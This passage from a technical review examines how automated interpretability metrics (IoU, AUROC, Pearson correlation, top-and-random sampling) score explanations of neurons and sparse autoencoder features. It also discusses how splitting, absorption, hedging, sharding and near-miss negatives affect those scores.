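| AUROC | 95.0% | 59.2% | no |
| Pearson, top-and-random sampling | 87.8% | 60.3% | no |
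| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | no |
| Spearman correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% | no |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it always ranks explanations in the same order as IoU. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at different thresholds for counting an input as covered. Of the 18 metrics, only the five marked "yes" clearly passed. Eleven failed, and two had inconclusive results.

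Cosine similarity can also be ruined by adding 1 to every activation of a neuron, even though this makes no functional difference because the next layer can absorb the change. Pearson correlation avoids this problem by subtracting the mean first, so it is probably the safer choice.

Real explanations that are too broad add related inputs rather than random ones, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the extra labels test with real categories. For neurons that detect one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they replaced the class with the smallest broader category in WordNet, a database of word meanings. As with random labels, recall never dropped and IoU almost always did. But balanced accuracy dropped for 65% of neurons with real categories and for none with random labels, although the researchers call the two sets of results essentially identical.

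Category size may explain this. For a perfect neuron that fires on 0.1% of images, a broader category must cover more than about three times as many images to lower balanced accuracy by 0.001. Many real categories are probably larger than that. But a drop of 0.001 would be too small to detect in a test with one or two hundred texts, so balanced accuracy still isn't a practical way to identify a broad explanation.

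A metric can pass both tests and still be poor at picking the right explanation. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore also tested the metrics on neurons whose function they knew, such as the output neurons of image classifiers. They scored every pairing of a neuron with a candidate explanation and measured how consistently the correct pairings scored highest, where 1 is perfect. Pearson correlation did best at 0.88, while IoU reached 0.81, AUROC 0.77 and recall 0.67. They acknowledge that output neurons may differ systematically from the hidden units researchers usually want to explain.

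### Why AUROC fails

The metrics that fail the extra labels test mostly do so on rare features. Suppose a simulated neuron fires on a share *γ* of inputs, and its explanation covers all of these and the same number of silent inputs. Its precision is 0.5 however rare the neuron is. The share of silent inputs that it covers is *γ*/(1 − *γ*), which shrinks towards zero as the neuron becomes rarer. Balanced accuracy falls by half of that share:

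$$\Delta = -\frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)}$$

Balanced accuracy falls by 0.056 when the neuron fires on 10% of inputs, but by only 0.0005 when it fires on 0.1%. IoU falls by 0.5 in both cases.

AUROC has the same problem. It compares random firing inputs with random silent ones, and a rare neuron has so many silent inputs that the ones the explanation wrongly covers are seldom drawn. In the simulations, AUROC fell by only 0.0008 for a neuron that fires on 0.1% of inputs. If the explanation only sorts inputs into covered and uncovered, and ties count as half, AUROC equals balanced accuracy.

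Among the scores in common use, detection with equal numbers of firing and random silent passages estimates balanced accuracy, while surprisal and embedding scoring use AUROC. SAE features are designed to fire rarely, and for such features these scores are good at detecting explanations that miss much of the firing but poor at detecting ones that cover too much.

### Why top-and-random sampling fails

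Simulation scoring uses Pearson correlation, which passes both tests if the texts are a random sample of the corpus, but OpenAI's top-and-random score does not use such a sample. Oikarinen and colleagues imitated that score with 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones. For a simulated neuron that fires on 1% of inputs, doubling the number of positive labels lowered the ordinary correlation by 0.148 but the top-and-random correlation by only 0.003. They explain that including so many highly activating inputs makes the metric behave more like recall. EleutherAI also describes simulation scoring as biased toward recall.

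Huang and colleagues had already worked through the probabilities. In the GPT-4 score that they examined, each explanation was tested on five top-activating texts and five random ones. They imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" and an explanation that covers "2000" and "2001". The explanation can lose marks only if "2001" turns up in one of the five random texts. If a share *p* of texts contain it, the chance of that is

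$$1-(1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

If *p* is 0.1%, for example, the chance is about 0.5%, so an explanation with half of its content wrong would get a perfect score in more than 99% of samples.

A sound metric therefore doesn't help if the sample is biased. In the "stop" example, suppose exactly one of the 50 random texts contains "stop". The table compares the metrics on the whole corpus with those on the sample.

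| Metric | Whole corpus | 50 firing and 50 random texts |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Precision | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| IoU | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.31 | 0.98 |

Oikarinen and colleagues note that evaluators can safely sample extra firing inputs if they correct for it afterwards. In this sample, each silent text represents 623 texts in the corpus and each firing text represents two. The one silent text with "stop" counts as 623 errors, so estimated precision drops from 0.98 to 100/723, or 0.14. The correction removes the bias but leaves the estimate very noisy. It would be 1.0 if none of the silent texts contained "stop", and 0.07 if two did. A reliable estimate requires either far more random texts or a direct sample of texts that the explanation covers.

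### Scoring only the texts on which the feature fires

Some evaluations use only inputs that activate the feature. In research on image models, a common method is to show people the images that activate a neuron most and ask whether the explanation fits them. Like other tests of this kind, it measures only recall. Oikarinen and colleagues say it is popular partly because it requires little labeling. Raters label only inputs on which the neuron fires, whereas most other metrics require labels for every input, including the vast majority that don't contain the concept.

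Anthropic's test of "specificity", which again means recall in the terms used here, has the same structure. The method that Bricken and colleagues used for Arabic script does not work for abstract concepts, so Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Opus to rate activating texts on a four-point scale:

| Rating | Relation of the explanation to the text |
|---|---|
| 0 | irrelevant to the whole text, compared with typical internet text |
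| 1 | vaguely related, or related only to a part far from the activating words |
| 2 | loosely related to the activating words, or related to nearby text |
| 3 | cleanly identifies the activating words |

They chose four features with straightforward interpretations from their SAEs and applied the scale to them. One responds to the Golden Gate Bridge and another to monuments and popular tourist attractions.

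A broad explanation can do well on this scale. Suppose someone mistakenly gave the Golden Gate Bridge feature the explanation "monuments and popular tourist attractions". Nearly every text about the bridge is about a popular tourist attraction, so the rater would have little reason to give low ratings. To notice the mistake, the rater would need to see texts about the Eiffel Tower or the Taj Mahal that don't activate the feature, but the test includes only activating texts. The comparison with typical internet text in the lowest rating may rule out an explanation as uninformative as "English prose", but not one that is several times too broad.

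If the test includes weak activations, it can detect an explanation that is too narrow. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to naming features after their strongest examples. It claims that the Golden Gate Bridge feature mostly fires on text unrelated to the bridge. If so, "the Golden Gate Bridge" has poor recall because it misses most of the texts that activate the feature, and many of the weakly activating texts should get low ratings. A broader explanation might well get better ratings on those texts, even if it was no more precise.

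### Direct tests on GPT-2 XL

Huang and colleagues measured precision by collecting texts that fit each explanation. They studied neurons rather than SAE features, but their work is still a useful check on what a high simulation score means. They sampled 300 explanations from about 1,700 that had scored at least 0.8. According to OpenAI, explanations with such scores accounted for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour, as assessed using GPT-4.

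To measure precision, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and write a sentence containing each one, then checked whether the neuron fired on those words. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for words on which the neuron fired and asked GPT-3.5 whether the explanation covered them. They checked the test sentences by hand, found more than 95% valid, and removed the incorrect and ambiguous ones.

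The average F1 was 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons scored 0.00, so the real explanations contained some information. But GPT-4's scores didn't help identify the better explanations, since their correlation with F1 was −0.1. All 300 explanations had GPT-4 scores between 0.8 and 1, though, and such a narrow range tends to weaken any correlation. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the gap between the high GPT-4 scores and low F1 scores to top-and-random sampling.

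The average precision of 0.64 is not what one would measure in ordinary text, because the 20 words for each explanation count equally, however common they are. Huang and colleagues also count any activation above zero as firing. This probably lowers recall, because weak activations are often unrelated to the strong ones that GPT-4 was given when it wrote the explanation.

The individual errors show that an explanation can be too broad and too narrow at once. GPT-4 explained one neuron as "days of the week". The neuron fired on "Wednesday" in "every Wednesday evening" but not on "Thursday" at the start of a sentence. None of the days it missed came after "on", and it fired consistently on "Google" and "Facebook" when they did. The preceding preposition seems to matter at least as much as the day.

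Another neuron had the explanation "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". Huang and colleagues swapped each word for its opposite, so that a "negligible" impact became a "drastic" one, and the neuron fired about as strongly as before. This explanation was too narrow, and something closer to "the size of a change" would have fitted better. They found at least six cases involving opposites among 100 explanations they inspected. In most of the recall errors, though, the neuron fired on an unrelated concept.

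Ambiguous wording adds to the uncertainty. More than 30% of the explanations in OpenAI's dataset contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could mean pizza toppings, Italian food or both. Others name a general category and then a special case, such as "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether a question mark should activate the neuron. A judge that reads such an explanation broadly will rarely miss a text that activates the neuron, and it will rarely lose points for the broad reading when the silent texts are random. Explanations about the form of words were less affected by such errors, with a precision of 0.78 compared with 0.62 for the rest.

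### Using the explanations to choose neurons

The test in which Huang and colleagues copied activations between prompts also shows whether the explanations pick out neurons that affect the model's output. They grouped neurons by concept, such as numbers, verbs or locations, and the groups covered about 80,000 explanations, or 27% of the total. For each concept they wrote tasks that GPT-2 XL could solve, such as completing "The capital of Canada is". Each task used 256 pairs of prompts.

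The researchers selected the neurons to copy in three ways: by the scores of GPT-4's explanations for the concept, at random, and by whether the neurons fired strongly on words for the concept and weakly on other words. On most tasks, neurons chosen by explanation had about as much effect as random ones, and only those for numbers had more. Neurons chosen by their activations had far more effect. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that tracked the concept best accounted for 80% of the effect.

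These results suggest that the explanations were part of the problem, because some groups of neurons did carry the concepts and the explanations did not identify them. The successful method differed by also considering activations outside the concept, which a recall-heavy score neglects. Even so, the effective groups contained hundreds of neurons, and Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough.

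### Measuring precision cheaply

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure precision for SAE features but found it extremely expensive with GPT-4 as the simulator. They instead used an improved version of Neuron to Graph (N2G), which explains a feature with a collection of short token sequences, some with wildcards, rather than in English. A program can search an entire corpus for these sequences without a judge, and their coverage is unambiguous.

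To build an explanation, N2G takes up to 16 texts on which the feature fires. It shortens each text from the left as long as the feature keeps at least half its original activation. It then replaces the remaining tokens one at a time with a padding token, and if the feature still fires, that position becomes a wildcard. For a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "can't", this procedure should keep the preceding word, because the feature doesn't fire without it. Recall is measured on another 16 texts on which the feature fires.

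The results varied widely. The N2G explanation of one GPT-2 feature had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while that of another had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05. On average, features were easiest to explain in SAEs that had many features but few firing at a time. But base rates affect precision here too. In an SAE with 2,048 features of which 512 fire on each token, the average feature fires on a quarter of all tokens, so even a random explanation would have an average precision of about 0.25. Gao and colleagues therefore describe such dense features as trivial to explain.

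N2G can express only very simple patterns, so it cannot replace an English explanation such as "errors in code". Gao and colleagues left to future work the problem of using little compute to estimate the precision of English explanations.

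## What happens to scores when related features fire together?

When an explanation is too broad, the extra texts it covers are often texts on which a related feature fires. A standard score reveals little about this, as an invented example shows. In a corpus of 10,000 texts, 100 mention coffee. Feature A fires on 60 of these and feature B on 50. Both fire on 30 of them, and neither fires on 20 of them or on any text that doesn't mention coffee. Feature A might respond to coffee bought in a café and feature B to coffee drunk in the morning.

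The phi coefficient measures how far two features fire together beyond chance. It is the Pearson correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

$$\varphi = \frac{n\,N_{AB} - N_A N_B}{\sqrt{N_A(n-N_A)\,N_B(n-N_B)}}$$

Here *n* is the number of texts, *N*<sub>A</sub> and *N*<sub>B</sub> are the numbers of texts on which each feature fires, and *N*<sub>AB</sub> is the number on which both fire. Over the whole corpus, φ is about 0.55, because A and B share 30 texts, while two independent features with the same frequencies would share 0.3 on average. Within the 100 coffee texts, independent features would share an average of 60 × 50 / 100 = 30 texts, the same number A and B share, so φ is zero there and the corpus-wide correlation comes entirely from the shared topic.

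Suppose the explainer describes both features as "coffee". Recall is 1.0 for both, while precision is 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B. Only 40 of the 9,940 texts on which A does not fire mention coffee, so a detection test that samples 50 of those 9,940 at random has an 82% chance of including no texts that mention coffee. Expected accuracy is 99.8% for A and 99.7% for B. The correct explanation of A, "coffee bought in a café", would score 0.2 percentage points higher than "coffee".

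The scores also stay the same when the overlap between A and B changes. In the next table, the number of texts on which each feature fires is fixed, and the number they share varies. The Jaccard index, or IoU, is the number of texts on which both features fire divided by the number on which at least one fires.

| Texts on which both fire | φ, whole corpus | φ, coffee texts only | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
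| 10 | 0.18 | −0.82 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| 50 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

In the top row, the features rarely fire together within the topic but are still positively correlated over the corpus. "Coffee" gets the same score in every row because each score depends on only one of the two features.

### How often SAE features fire together

In a project that began in summer 2024, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom measured how often features fire together in SAEs for GPT-2 Small, which had between 768 and 49,152 features, and in SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models. For each pair of features, they counted the tokens on which both fired and compared that count with the number expected if they fired independently. Many pairs fired together less often than expected, and a few much more often. Strong co-firing was rarer in SAEs with more features.

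They then linked features with a high Jaccard index and removed weak links until no cluster had more than 200 members. Only a small fraction of features ended up in clusters. This procedure probably misses some related features. If one feature fires on 1,000 tokens and another fires on only 100 of those tokens, their Jaccard index is just 0.1, even though the second never fires without the first.

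*MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) reports that in an SAE with 20,480 features for GPT-2 large, the mean absolute value of φ over about 209 million pairs was 0.0023. A pair like A and B is therefore far from typical, but an average over all pairs gives little information about how many closely related features a given feature has.

Both studies count how often features fire on the same token, but a judge in a detection test reads whole passages. If feature A fires on "café" and feature B on "morning" in the same passage, they don't co-fire on any token, but the passage is a positive example for both. Token counts therefore understate the overlap that matters for detection.

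Some of the clusters found by Clarke and colleagues show how co-firing can make a reasonable explanation look wrong. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature fires on "some of" and another on "all of", and both fire on "many of". The balance between them shifts as the meaning moves towards "almost all of". A judge that takes the explanation "the phrase *some of*" literally would predict that the feature doesn't fire on "many of", which would lower the explanation's recall. In GPT-2 Small, features for different senses of "how" fire together when the sense is ambiguous, so an explanation that correctly names one sense would also score lower on those texts. Clarke and colleagues still found that most features in clusters made sense individually.

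Features can also combine in ways that a fixed list of labels doesn't allow for. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) gives the example of the attributes "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat", which may share a feature for "yellow" while other features represent the body part. If researchers match each attribute to a single feature, they may select the "yellow" feature three times and conclude that it is polysemantic, even though it only represents "yellow".

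### Splitting

In larger dictionaries, several narrow features often replace a broad one. For example, Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their dictionary of 1 million features, two in the one with 4 million and eleven in the one with 34 million.

When a feature splits into narrower ones, the old explanation has lower precision for each of them but the same recall. Suppose that 1,100 texts in a million mention San Francisco. If a single feature fires on all of them, the explanation "San Francisco" has a precision of 1.0. If eleven features each fire on a different 100 of them, its precision for each feature is only 0.09. Recall is 1.0 in both cases, and balanced accuracy falls only from 100% to 99.95%, so an explainer could give all eleven features the same description with little effect on this score.

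Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied splitting using an easily checked concept, the first letter of a token. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's activations, to predict the letter from a few SAE features at a time. If adding one more feature raised the probe's F1 by more than 0.03, they counted a split. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, "starts with L" had split into one feature for lowercase *l* and another for uppercase *L*. Chanin and colleagues don't regard this as a problem in itself, because both features are easy to identify. But when explanations are scored, "starts with L" is too broad for either feature.

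An SAE can keep splitting some concepts into more and more features. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) considers concepts that occupy several dimensions instead of a single direction. An SAE that can use *d* directions at once can represent a *d*-dimensional concept with *d* directions. If it can use only fewer than *d* at once, the total number it needs grows without limit as the permitted reconstruction error shrinks.

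The days of the week may be an example, since earlier work found that language models represent them in a circle. If only one direction can fire at a time, *n* evenly spaced directions leave a relative error of up to sin(π/*n*), which is 0.38 for eight directions, 0.20 for sixteen and 0.10 for thirty-two. With more directions, each would cover a smaller arc of the circle, but the explanation "days of the week" would fit all of them equally well.

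### Absorption

In feature absorption, a general feature fails to fire on some cases it should cover, and a more specific feature fires on them instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 2B that fires on most tokens starting with *s* but not on "short". A separate feature fires on variants of "short".

Training produces this arrangement because of the sparsity penalty. Suppose two perpendicular concepts, "starts with S" and "short", are both present at strength 1. With a separate feature for each, the SAE needs two activations of 1, for a total penalty of 2. If the "short" feature instead points halfway between the two concepts, it can rebuild the same vector alone with an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. The SAE therefore does better if the "starts with S" feature doesn't fire on "short".

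Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a small simulation with four concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE learned one clean feature for each. When one concept occurred only together with another, the SAE still learned clean features for the two unrelated concepts, but its feature for the general concept stopped firing when the specific one was present, and the specific feature's decoder direction became the sum of both concepts' directions.

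In Gemma, the researchers also tested whether the "short" feature carries the information about the first letter. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the general feature's. But on "short" it fires about five times as strongly as the general feature usually does, so it contributes a similar amount in that direction. Switching it off made the model much worse at naming the letter, but had no significant effect if the researchers first removed the part of the feature that pointed along the probe.

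The explanation "starts with S" loses precision when it covers tokens where the feature doesn't fire, which Chanin and colleagues call a loss of recall for the feature. First-letter features tended to have this problem in SAEs where few features fire per token. In SAEs where many features fire per token, the explanations tended to have good precision but poor recall. No SAE feature matched the linear probes.

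To estimate how common absorption is, they collected tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the relevant first-letter features fired. They counted a token as absorption if one other feature had by far the largest effect on the answer and also pointed slightly in the probe's direction. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, and the rate was higher in wider and sparser ones. These rates are probably too low, because the method misses cases in which several features absorb the general feature together or the general feature fires weakly.

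Absorption also hides related features from searches based on co-firing. Suppose a general coffee feature fires on 85 of the 100 coffee texts, and an espresso feature fires on the other 15 instead. The two never fire together, and their φ over the whole corpus is −0.004, close to the value for unrelated features. The explanation "coffee" has a precision of 0.85 for the general feature. Changing it to "coffee, except espresso" would raise precision to 1.0 but wrongly suggest that the network doesn't treat espresso as coffee.

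### Correlated concepts in one feature

A narrow SAE has the opposite problem, because it has too few features for all the concepts. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that such an SAE tends to mix correlated concepts into one feature, which the paper calls hedging. Hedging comes from the reconstruction error, unlike absorption, which comes from the sparsity penalty.

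In one of their simulations, an SAE with a single feature has to represent two concepts, which we can call coffee and espresso. Espresso occurs only with coffee. Coffee occurs alone in 30% of inputs, both occur in 10%, and neither occurs in the rest. If the feature points exactly along coffee, the expected squared error is 0.10, all of it from the missing espresso. The error is lowest, at 0.07, when the feature leans about 17 degrees towards espresso, because this makes the reconstruction slightly worse when coffee occurs alone but much better when both occur.

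The mixed feature still fires on exactly the texts that mention coffee, so the explanation "coffee" has perfect precision and recall. But the feature fires about 30% more strongly when espresso is present, so the strongest examples would all be about espresso. An explainer given only those examples would probably produce the explanation "espresso". That explanation has a recall of 0.25, but it would score well if tested only on top-activating texts.

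Hedging can also occur when concepts aren't nested. If espresso sometimes appeared without coffee, the mixed feature might fire weakly on espresso alone, and the explanation "coffee" would lose recall. A strong enough sparsity penalty can prevent hedging when the correlation is weak. If two concepts tend not to occur together, the feature instead includes a negative component of the second concept, and a stronger penalty doesn't help.

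Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in real SAEs by adding 64 new features to trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B and continuing training. If the old features had been hedging, their decoder directions should change along the directions of the new features as the new features come to represent those concepts separately. They subtracted the change along random directions to account for noise. The remaining change was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer than in larger ones, but it was above zero even at 65,536 features, the largest size tested.

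They also added a single feature to an SAE with 8,192 features. The new feature fired on links to CSS files, which control the appearance of web pages. The existing feature that changed most fired on "rel", an HTML attribute that web pages use to link to CSS and other files. Before the addition, the "rel" feature had apparently included part of the CSS concept.

Widening an SAE reduces hedging but increases absorption. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size, reduce absorption but have more hedging in their small inner dictionaries. Chanin and colleagues got better results on several benchmarks by giving the inner dictionaries less weight, though they don't expect any single weighting to remove both problems.

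Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, give an exact condition for merging in a simplified model. Their SAE has two features, both of which can fire at once, for three concepts *i*, *j* and *k*. Replacing a feature for *j* with a joint feature for *i* and *j* lowers the error if

$$p_{ij} + p_{ijk} > p_j + p_{jk}$$

Each *p* is the probability that exactly the listed concepts are present. Merging helps if *j* occurs with *i* more often than without it.

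Mencattini and colleagues conclude that joint occurrence, not correlation, causes merging. Suppose *i* and *j* each occur in 1% of texts and together in 0.4%. Their correlation is 0.39, but a joint feature would be wrong more often than right. However, the simplified model lets a feature include only all or none of a concept. In the coffee simulation, coffee occurs without espresso three times as often as with it, so complete merging would not help, but a partial mixture does. The disagreement with *Feature Hedging* may therefore come largely from how much mixing the model permits.

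*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) also finds that its training algorithm can recover all the underlying concepts only if their co-occurrence stays below a critical threshold.

A merged feature can be easier to explain than the narrower features that would replace it. Levinson trained an ordinary SAE on GPT-2 large, and it has one feature for both senses of "too", as in "too hot" and "me too". Levinson also trained an SAE that is penalized when a small set of shared directions can easily reconstruct its decoder directions. This SAE has different features for the two senses. The word "let" has one feature in the ordinary SAE and three in the penalized one. The table gives the features' scores in a version of fuzzing where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

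| Word | Merged feature | Narrower features |
|---|---|---|
| too | 0.73 | 0.68, 0.17 |
| let | 0.64 | 0.65, 0.50, 0.27 |

Levinson expects merged features to score poorly because no coherent description fits them. On average, the new SAE did score slightly higher, at 0.248 compared with 0.230. But "the word *too*" is a simple and accurate description of a feature that fires on both senses, whereas describing only one sense requires more care. The two senses also aren't completely separate in the new SAE, since the merged feature's correlations with the two narrower features, 0.71 and 0.80, are only possible if the narrower features correlate with each other at 0.14 or more.

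Mencattini and colleagues question whether automated interpretability scores track polysemanticity at all. Their theory implies that a less mixed SAE requires either more firing features or a larger reconstruction error. They compared pairs of Gemma SAEs in which one SAE was at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. That SAE should be the more mixed of the two, but in 89% of pairs it had the higher automated interpretability score from SAEBench. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the theory concerns the least mixed SAE possible within given limits and doesn't predict how mixed trained SAEs will be.

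### Sharding

Zhang and Wang describe another pattern, feature sharding, in which features have nearly the same decoder direction but fire in separate contexts. For example, an SAE might have no general feature for colour, but several features that each add the colour direction in a different grammatical context. Training does little to prevent this. Merging two features that always fire together would reduce the sparsity penalty, but merging shards that fire one at a time would not. Sharding also helps the SAE avoid features that never fire.

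The detailed example comes from an SAE with about 65,000 features for Pythia-160M, a small language model. Feature 41902 fires on the definite article, "the" or "The". Feature 46571 fires on possessive determiners, "whose" and the possessive *'s*.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of the decoder directions | 0.74 |
| Cosine similarity of the encoder directions | 0.21 |
| Firings of feature 41902 | 316 |
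| Firings of feature 46571 | 57 |
| Shared firings | 7 |
| Jaccard index | 0.019 |

To compare the features' effects, Zhang and Wang added each decoder direction, at equal strength, to the model's activations on 18 prompts where neither feature was firing. They measured the change in the model's score for one fixed next token, "aim". The article feature raised the score by 0.556 on average, with increases on 15 prompts, and the possessive feature raised it by 0.611 on average, with increases on 16. The cosine similarity between the two sets of effects was 0.943. The average increase was 0.472 larger than for control pairs with less similar decoder directions.

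The effects are surprisingly similar for two features that hardly ever fire together, but the test covered only one pair on 18 prompts. A cosine similarity of 0.74 is also an angle of 42 degrees, so the directions are far from identical.

An explainer could plausibly describe both features as "determiners". Even if this explanation covered only the 366 tokens on which at least one feature fired, its precision would be 0.86 for the article feature and 0.16 for the possessive feature. It would actually also cover words such as "a" and "this", which would lower its precision. "Definite articles" and "possessive determiners" would describe the firing much better, but they would wrongly suggest that the features do different things. An explanation can correctly describe when a feature fires and still mislead readers about how many distinct directions the SAE has learned.

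Zhang and Wang also examined a larger set of feature pairs with similar decoder directions. The two features fired at largely separate positions in 21.5% of pairs, and one feature's firing positions lay largely within the other's in 15.3%. The remaining pairs, about 63%, presumably overlapped in part. These figures are averages over SAEs, each weighted equally.

The 21.5% and 15.3% figures do not directly measure sharding and absorption, respectively. Zhang and Wang associate absorption with nested firing, but in the simulation from *A is for Absorption* the general and specific features never fire together. Their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.71, just above the 0.7 threshold that Zhang and Wang mainly use for redundancy, so such a pair would count among those that fire separately. Distinguishing absorption from sharding also requires checking whether the specific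 feature adds something of its own, as the "short" feature does.

The features that contribute most to an SAE's total activation tend to have the most partners with similar decoder directions. In the median SAE, the top quarter of features had 1.64 times as many of these partners as the average active feature. Features with more similar decoder directions also tend to have more similar explanations, with a Spearman correlation of 0.42. Some features may therefore share a description because they add similar things to the network, even where they fire on different texts.

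### One explanation for four kinds of feature

The table compares the four patterns using the coffee corpus. In each row, the explanation is "coffee", and the detection test uses equal numbers of texts where the feature fires and random texts where it doesn't. The numbers are again invented.

| Pattern | Where the feature fires | Precision | Recall | Expected detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
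| Splitting | 25 texts about coffee in cafés | 0.25 | 1.00 | 99.6% |
| Absorption | 85 coffee texts, but not the 15 about espresso | 0.85 | 1.00 | 99.9% |
| Merging | 100 coffee texts and 50 about breakfast without coffee | 1.00 | 0.67 | 83% |
| Sharding | 50 coffee texts that are questions | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99.7% |

The explanation "coffee" scores noticeably lower only for the merged feature, even though that is the only feature that fires on every text the explanation covers. The split feature does not fire on three-quarters of those texts, yet "coffee" still scores 99.6% for it.

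If all the silent texts in the test mentioned coffee, accuracy would fall to 50% for the split, absorbed and sharded features. That score would be appropriate for the split feature, because "coffee in cafés" is a better explanation. For the absorbed feature, a nearly correct explanation would score as badly as one with a precision of 0.25. For the sharded feature, "coffee in questions" would predict the firing better, but "coffee" might better describe what the feature adds to the network.

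## Do near-miss texts expose a broad explanation?

Near-miss texts resemble the texts that activate a feature but don't activate it themselves. Testing an explanation on them can reveal that it is too broad, which random texts usually fail to do. How much they reveal depends on where they come from.

### Texts close to the activating ones

Researchers can search a corpus for near-miss texts using vectors from an encoder, as in embedding scoring. For each activating text, they find the texts with the nearest vectors and keep those on which the feature doesn't fire. In 2024, EleutherAI listed a search like this, using the small language model BERT, among its ideas for future work.

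Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, use similarity to find sentences that resemble activating ones but do not activate the feature. They report that these sentences falsify explanations more effectively and expose biases in existing methods. They think automatic explanations tend to be too broad and to overlook polysemanticity, so they replace the single phrase with a structured explanation made of separate components, which a tree-based explainer refines step by step. The structured format and the tree-based explainer both improved the explanations.

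Near-miss texts should be more informative when an explanation lists its components separately. Suppose a feature fires on Korean text and on HTTP requests, and the explainer lists "Korean text" and "anything about websites". Near misses about web design would count against only the second component. If the explanation were a single phrase, its score would fall, but we couldn't tell which half was wrong.

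How well a similarity search works depends on how it measures similarity. If its encoder mostly captures topic, a search for a coffee feature will find other texts about cafés. For a feature that fires on "whose", it will find texts on the same subjects as the activating examples, but these may not contain a possessive.

### Texts from neighbouring features

Near-miss texts can also come from other features in the same SAE. EleutherAI took the ten features with the most similar decoder directions, collected the ten strongest activating texts of each, and used them as negatives in detection. Balanced accuracy fell from over 80% to about chance. It rose again when the texts came from more distant neighbours.

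Part of that fall may be an error in the test. Similar features often fire on the same texts, and EleutherAI did not remove the texts on which both fired, so some of the supposed negatives were really positives. Let *R* be the share of firing texts that the judge accepts, *F* the share of true near misses that it accepts, and *q* the share of mislabelled texts among the negatives. If the judge treats mislabelled texts like any other firing texts, then

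$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,(1-q)(R-F)$$

With *R* at 0.9 and *F* at 0.1, accuracy is 0.90 when no texts are mislabelled, 0.70 when half are, and 0.54 when 90% are. Co-firing alone could push a good explanation's accuracy close to chance only if the neighbours' strongest texts nearly always activated the explained feature too. The recovery in accuracy with distance doesn't show whether co-firing is the cause, because distant neighbours probably share fewer texts with the feature and also differ more from it in meaning.

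In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan avoid the error by keeping only texts on which the explained feature is inactive and a feature with a similar decoder direction is active. They tested one SAE for each of eight language models, with 3,072 to 16,384 features per SAE. Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Small 24B alternated as explainer and judge. The score is the AUROC of the judge's log odds of "yes" over "no". The table gives the results for 100 random features per SAE.

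| Model | Qwen explains, random texts | Qwen explains, near misses | Mistral explains, random texts | Mistral explains, near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.677 | 0.714 | 0.672 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.723 | 0.641 | 0.704 | 0.638 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.773 | 0.668 | 0.734 | 0.665 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.812 | 0.700 | 0.791 | 0.713 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.789 | 0.670 | 0.764 | 0.673 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.819 | 0.675 | 0.783 | 0.691 |
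| Gemma-2-2B | 0.832 | 0.708 | 0.786 | 0.705 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.833 | 0.675 | 0.777 | 0.675 |
| Average | 0.792 | 0.677 | 0.757 | 0.679 |

The score fell for every model, by 0.04 to 0.16. On average, near misses removed 39% of the advantage over chance when Qwen wrote the explanations and 30% when Mistral did. An AUROC of 0.68 means the judge rates a near miss above a firing text about one time in three. An explanation's breadth hardly affects AUROC when the negatives are random, but here all the negatives are close to the feature in decoder direction.

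The drop is clear but much smaller than EleutherAI's. Co-firing probably explains some of the difference, and dictionary size may explain some too. EleutherAI's GPT-2 SAE had about 131,000 features and Delisle and Tan's had 3,072, so the nearest neighbours in the larger one were probably closer.

Delisle and Tan also scored explanations of the 100 features in each SAE whose removal most harmed the model's predictions. In many standard SAEs, these features mostly combine to reconstruct one dominant direction, and their explanations scored poorly even against random texts, so Delisle and Tan also trained SAEs with that direction removed. Explanations of the important features in these SAEs averaged 0.74 against random texts and 0.62 against near misses with Qwen as the explainer, while explanations of random features averaged 0.68 against near misses. Researchers often choose features to study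 by this kind of importance, so the explanations they rely on may be less specific than average.

Texts from neighbouring features are not always harder to reject than random texts. When Mistral explained the important features of the standard Qwen-2.5-7B SAE, the score rose from 0.586 against random texts to 0.625 against near misses. Features with similar decoder directions can fire in quite different contexts, as in feature sharding, and a judge may find those contexts easy to reject.

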